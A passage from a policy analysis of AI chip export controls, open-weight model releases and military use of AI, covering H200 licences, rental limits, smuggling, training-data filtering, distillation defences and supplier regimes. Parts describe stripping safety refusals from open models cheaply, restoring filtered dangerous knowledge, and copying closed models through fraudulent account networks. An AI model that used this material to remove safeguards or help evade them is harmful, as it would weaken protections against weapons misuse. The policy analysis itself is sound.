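American chips would still matter even if Huang is right about the PLA's own computers. McFaul and Bresnick point out that commercial laboratories, rather than the government, develop China's most capable models, and that the laboratories trained many of these models, including DeepSeek's, on American-designed hardware. A PLA unit that installs DeepSeek on a Huawei server therefore benefits from the Nvidia chips used to train the model. This is the better argument for controls, because it doesn't depend on a handful of tenders. However, it holds only if the controls slow the laboratories, some of which are trying to rely less on American suppliers. Z.ai reportedly uses Huawei chips for training, while DeepSeek and Alibaba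 have promised to use more domestic chips for inference.

### The H200 licences

The United States has loosened its policy on direct sales. In December 2025 the Trump administration moved to allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on licences for such sales from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers. Buyers must also screen their own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, and military use remains banned.

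That ban wouldn't stop a PLA unit from downloading a Qwen model that Alibaba had trained on H200s for civilian customers.

The US government had approved many more AI chips for China than had arrived by July 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licence records from a House committee that cover Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026 and mark them "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the licences.

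Beijing also restricted Chinese companies' access to H200 chips. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August under Chinese import licences, and each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the company sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but it had no plans for more and did not explain why. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were reportedly stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

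The sales figure and the chip estimate are hard to reconcile. If nearly all 600,000 chips arrived after Kessler's statement in July, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would average $4,000 a chip, and an H200 costs several times that. Nvidia may not have booked most of the sales yet, or the estimate may be too high. If the estimate is right, the chips could support 17 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each, lasting 100 days. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips have already reached China, and Beijing decides whether Chinese laboratories may use them.

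### The new limits on rented computing power

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. Data centres in Malaysia became a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*.

The rule that took effect on 19 November requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. A licence is also required if a data centre takes on such customers after it has the chips. Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

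Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The bureau says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

There are two main exemptions. The limit on data centres doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks videos for a social media feed. The licence requirement for the five countries doesn't apply to chips for companies with American headquarters, as long as monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore still equip a data centre in Malaysia, but it would need a licence to rent a large part of it to Alibaba.

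Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a large amount as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across one data centre or several that work as a single system. The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for roughly 15,800 units:

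12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with about 50,000 high-end chips, which works out to the same value per chip.

A training run of 10^26 operations would take nearly 13 years on 760 H100s, so the rule is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model on rented chips. But the same chips could train DeepSeek V3 from scratch in five months, or do the distillation in the table in 37 hours. A laboratory could therefore copy a model and stay under the threshold, though it would need a licence for the larger runs that produce a strong new base model. A PLA unit that rented sixteen H100s would use only 2% of the allowance, so it would be unlikely to trigger the threshold unless the same data centre also had much bigger Chinese customers. The older rules on military users could still apply.

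### Doubts about enforcement

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the controls. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, that would be about a million H100s, or fewer of a newer, faster chip.

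Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from public trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Some of the gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which the researchers consider too high for anything except AI servers. They put the value of these servers at about $11 billion or more in 2026. This is good evidence of a large indirect trade, though customs data alone can't show which shipments broke the law. SemiAnalysis also sells its more detailed figures, so outsiders can't check the full estimate.

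The new rule does little about smuggling, since people already breaking the law can keep doing so. Nanos and colleagues note that it also lets a Chinese company build a data centre inside the United States and use it from China, because the chips never leave the country. A supplier is liable only if it knows, or should know, who the final customer is, and a front company can hide that. A firm could also claim that its chips run a recommender system and then use them to train a language model. This would break the rule, but the two jobs look much alike from outside the building.

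It is also uncertain how well BIS will enforce the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which a Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted by Stan had never seen happen before. BIS must now enforce another department's rule, months after its head reportedly hurried staff to approve H200 sales. Companies may also challenge the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

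Even so, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused loans for related projects. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's news summary of that firm's work, reports that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled. It adds that Chinese laboratories may move training back to China and keep foreign data centres for inference. Training there would use up scarce domestic chips, so the rule could slow the laboratories even if many data centres get around it.

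### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia, Iran and North Korea are all on the American arms-embargo list, so the November rule covers their companies too. It applies to data centres anywhere abroad, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a limit on data centres in embargoed countries. The rule probably changes little for these three states. Older controls and sanctions already block nearly all direct sales of advanced chips to them, and there is no public sign that any of their militaries rents hundreds of American chips abroad.

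They also need far fewer chips than a Chinese laboratory does. Sixteen H100s, in two ordinary servers, could hold a model the size of DeepSeek V3 at 8 bits per parameter, with about half their memory left for the text the model is processing. On the assumptions used above, the chips could run about 600 agents at once, or perhaps 60 at a tenth of that efficiency. Either number would be plenty for a missile design office. Smugglers can carry sixteen chips in a few suitcases, and a smaller model would need only one or two chips.

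Russia is a partial exception because Sber trains its own large models and needs a steady supply of hardware. The steep fall in Russia's chip imports suggests that the controls have made this training harder. They matter less to Russian developers who build on Qwen, and hardly at all to contractors who only run it.

The larger effect of chip limits on Russia, Iran and North Korea is indirect. If a chip shortage delays the next Kimi or Qwen by six months, Russian and Iranian engineers wait six months longer for it. But a shortage could also encourage a company that lacks the chips to serve customers around the world to publish its weights, so that customers can run the model on their own hardware. If that is part of why Chinese laboratories publish so much, tighter chip controls could leave all three states with weaker models but continued free access to them.

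## What could governments do about copied models, and at what cost?

Chip limits can slow the laboratories that make new models, but they do little about a model that an army already has. Governments have other options, some before a model is published and others only once a weapon is being built. Each has drawbacks, many of which would affect people outside the military.

### Delaying the release of the strongest weights

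Nobody can recall published weights, so the simplest proposal is to test a model before release and withhold it if it is too dangerous, either permanently or until defenders have prepared. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. It published smaller versions first and released the full model nine months after announcing it. By then, two graduate students had built a similar model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

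OpenAI delayed a release again in July 2025, this time to run more safety tests on gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that even this version was less capable than o3, one of the company's closed models. The tests didn't cover conventional weapons. OpenAI published the weights that August.

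No American law requires such tests, and the voluntary government review introduced in June 2026 apparently leaves out open-weight models.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long keeping a model closed can delay others from gaining similar capabilities. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release in the spring of 2026. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well. A five-month delay is useful in cybersecurity, because companies can find and repair flaws in that time, but it is less useful against a missile programme that will run for ten years.

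The main objection to delaying American releases is that the leading publishers of weights are Chinese. The best American open-weight model is well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a delay would currently make very little difference to an Iranian engineer. Beijing may also impose limits. The House committees say it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. That would affect Russia, Iran and North Korea far more than any American rule, but would not affect the PLA's access.

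### What would be lost with open weights?

Limits on release would also affect millions of people who have nothing to do with weapons. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works, test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning, or check whether it derives from another model. Outsiders can do little of this with a closed model unless its provider helps.

Businesses value cheap models that they can adapt. The House committees want American companies to stop relying on Chinese models, but even they found that these companies choose them for cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere used Chinese models for customer service, programming and inventory. Jensen Huang of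 Nvidia, which sells the chips that run both Chinese and American models, says American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price.

Open weights also protect users from decisions made by a few companies and the government that regulates them. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, customers everywhere lost them for more than two weeks. A hospital running Kimi, a Chinese model, on its own servers wouldn't have been affected. However, the House committees note that some new licences for Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so the next version may not be free.

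If the US government restricted American open-weight models, many of their users would probably switch to Chinese ones. Congress is instead advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Private investors are also backing American open models. Reflection AI, an American start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

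This policy also has a military drawback, because any American model good enough to win customers from Kimi will be just as easy to download in Tehran. The drawback is small while an equally good Chinese model is available, but it would grow if the American model became better.

### Can developers make a model useless for weapons work?

Developers could keep publishing weights if they could make the dangerous abilities hard to use or restore. Refusals alone won't achieve this. The House committees estimated that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing, and EdgeRunner's researchers removed most of a military model's refusals with little loss of ability.

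A more durable approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation and did not visibly harm unrelated abilities. The filtered models substantially resisted later attempts to teach them the missing subject, even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood.

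That sounds like a lot of training, but it takes only

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations,

or about ten hours on one H100, for roughly $20. An army could afford thousands of times as much. The better protection is that good text on biological weapons is scarce and hard to assemble.

Other experiments have had more modest results or used very small models. In 2025 Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. The model lost a third of its advantage over random guessing on questions about those weapons but kept its useful abilities. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) steered unwanted knowledge into particular weights during training and then deleted those weights. Restoring the removed biology knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an older removal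 method. Their model had about 250 million parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi's size.

Developers have had less success reducing models' ability to hack, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, was still good at attacking simulated networks after Moonshot reduced its ability to write exploits.

Filtering training data for conventional weapons is probably closer to filtering it for hacking than for biology, because much of the engineering in a guided rocket is also in textbooks on aircraft, satellites and robots. A filter strict enough to remove that material would make the model less useful to civilian engineers, while one that removed only documents mentioning missiles would leave the underlying mathematics in place. Anthropic's finding that reasoning carries over between subjects makes effective filtering even harder.

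Armies also have the information that the filter removes from training data. A state arms maker can fine-tune a model on its own designs and test reports, or put them in the prompt without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Retrieval systems, such as the one in NORINCO's patent, put documents into the prompt.

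Filtering training data could still remove a few subjects with little civilian use, such as warhead design. This would mainly hinder small groups that have no archive of their own.

### Acting against unauthorised distillation

Banning accounts hasn't stopped Chinese laboratories from copying closed models. Anthropic found one reseller network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced each one the company banned. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

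Anthropic has therefore begun to limit what an account can extract. One measure, called "preserved thinking", stops customers from altering the conversation record they send back to Claude, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to collect. Anthropic started with new accounts on 31 August 2026. According to its help page, the restriction covers every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through the company's programming interface. Zhou reports that Anthropic also cuts the quotas of suspected copiers and charges them for some requests that return nothing useful.

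Anthropic says these measures reduced the reasoning that copiers could extract by 90% to 99%. If the same cut applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 15 million would remain at 90% and 1.5 million at 99%. At a low estimate of 1,000 tokens each, that is 15 billion or 1.5 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for DeepSeek-R1 had an estimated 6.4 billion, so a campaign of Alibaba's size could still be well worth running if the cut were only 90%.

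The company acknowledges lost revenue, high engineering costs and possible disruption to legitimate customers. It also warns that copiers will move to less protected services. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* proposes minimum defensive standards across the industry, which would address this problem. Such standards could include identity checks, but honest customers would lose some privacy, and a front company with real documents might pass the checks.

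The competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to warn each other about distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Forum has only six members, according to its publication *The AI Security Landscape*, so a reseller can look for a provider outside it.

The US government has mostly threatened action so far. On 21 July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington could sanction foreign developers found to be stealing from American companies. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Several proposals are before Congress.

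| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Publicly list foreign copiers and expose them to export controls and sanctions | Approved by a House committee in April 2026; not law by mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have a federal agency write voluntary standards against distillation | Sponsors made it public in October 2026 |
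| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Bar federal agencies from Chinese models and software built on them | Introduced on 1 October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bar the Defense Department from models by ten named Chinese developers, and from derivatives | Still a proposal in mid-October 2026 |

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) is the most direct response to copying. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says that copiers would become eligible for the Entity List and for sanctions that block their assets. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimates that it would cost $35 million through 2031 and affect very few additional people or companies. In November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass it.

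Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the Cyber Defense Act would leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology with the awkward job of defining a distillation attack and distinguishing it from ordinary sharing among developers. The last two proposals concern what the American government buys, and they could reduce Chinese developers' sales but would do nothing to stop copying.

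Several critics think the US government is focusing on the wrong problem. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, since any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He would impose sanctions for large-scale fraud instead, which he expects to slow Chinese laboratories but not stop them. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* warns that the phrase "distillation attack" will stigmatize a technique that researchers and businesses depend on. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict anything.

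An article in Just Security argues that companies' technical defences haven't changed the incentive to copy, and that the government has its own interest in keeping copied abilities away from the Chinese military.

Sanctions may not change the incentive either. Z.ai has kept publishing some of the world's best open-weight models while on the Entity List. Blocking sanctions would hurt a company more than the Entity List does, because they would cut it off from American customers and make foreign banks wary of it. But the government would have to prove, or at least assert, which laboratory was behind the fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's restrictions don't require that knowledge, so they are the more promising measure for now, although only Anthropic has measured their effect.

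### An agreement among suppliers

Governments have controlled dangerous technology through groups of supplier countries before. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water. In response, the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members generally sell reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that accept international inspections. In 1987 seven Western industrial states set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its members have a strong presumption against exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, or the main subsystems of such missiles.

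Neither club is a treaty. Each member applies the guidelines through its own export law.

| | Missile regime | Nuclear group | An agreement on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 35, including Russia | 48, including Russia and China | Would need at least the United States and China |
| What a buyer needs | Many parts, and replacements | Fuel and large plants | One file |
| Checks after a sale | Assurances, sometimes inspections | International inspectors count the material | None once the file is public |
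| If one supplier breaks ranks | Its customers benefit | Its customers benefit | Everyone benefits |

The missile regime has slowed some programmes. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s, after suppliers tightened their controls and the United States applied pressure. But North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles to Iran, Syria and others. If a similar regime covered model weights, a single country outside it could supply the whole world.

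One advantage of an agreement on weights is that so few companies can train a leading model. Two governments could cover nearly all of them today, whereas dozens of countries can make missile parts. This advantage may not last as chips improve and distillation lets more developers catch up.

Beijing would also want something in return, most likely better access to chips. An agreement on publication would not restrict either country's armed forces, including the PLA.

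Diplomacy hasn't come close to such a bargain. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, during the dispute over Kimi K3, Reuters reported that the United States and China planned to hold talks on AI in September. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) said the talks would cover AI governance and safety, and that the copying accusations were likely to raise tensions beforehand.

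Wider forums deal with how armies use AI rather than who may have it. REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, produces voluntary principles. At its third meeting, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed them, but the United States and China did not. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, with 159 votes in favour. Russia and North Korea voted against it.

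Many countries outside the West suspect that supplier clubs exist to preserve their members' advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government trade institute, blamed the American sanctions threats on a "technological hegemony mindset" in the Global Times article *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026). Chinese state media can be expected to say this, but India has made a similar complaint for decades.

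In 1992 the United States sanctioned India's space agency for buying Russian rocket engines and the technology to make them, citing the Missile Technology Control Regime. The engines burned super-cold fuel, which makes them useful for launching satellites but impractical for a missile that must be ready to fire. India flew its own version successfully in 2014 and joined the regime two years later. The controls delayed a civilian programme for years and led India to depend less on foreign suppliers.

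A limit on weights could have the same effect on countries that have no frontier laboratory. They would have to rent models from American or Chinese companies, or go without. In July 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN calling for help to develop AI in developing countries. Suppliers could offer guaranteed access to hosted models in exchange for restraint, much as the nuclear treaty system promises civilian technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. But after the sudden shutdown of June 2026, few governments would trust such a guarantee.

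### Controlling parts and strengthening defences

The remaining option is to assume that hostile armies will have good models and to make it harder for them to turn software into weapons. Libya's nuclear programme is an encouraging precedent. In October 2003 Western governments diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Libya already had a bomb design from the network, but it couldn't make the material for a bomb without centrifuges. It gave up the programme that December, although secret negotiations had begun before the ship was diverted.

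Drone parts are much harder to stop than centrifuges because most are commercial electronics sold in enormous numbers. Russia still obtains them after years of sanctions. Russia's veto in 2024 also ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, although eleven governments set up their own team that October to track violations.

Even leaky controls on parts have an advantage over controls on weights, because an army has to keep buying parts but has to obtain a model's weights only once. Russia launches thousands of Molniya drones, and each needs its own motor, battery and camera. Every shipment gives investigators another chance to find the supplier, and smugglers charge more when the risk is higher.

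Governments can also prepare for attacks by people with good models. The House committees report that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. They recommend sharing more threat information and strengthening defences. Defenders can run the same open-weight models to find flaws in their own systems, but this helps only if they repair the flaws quickly.

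Cheap drones pose a similar cost problem. A Patriot missile costs around $4 million, while a Shahed costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a country that relies on Patriots can run out of money or missiles first. Ukraine now also uses interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Defending a whole country this way is still expensive, because the defender has to cover every target the attacker might choose. But an interceptor works equally well whether the attacking drone's software came from a copied model, a free download or a human programmer.
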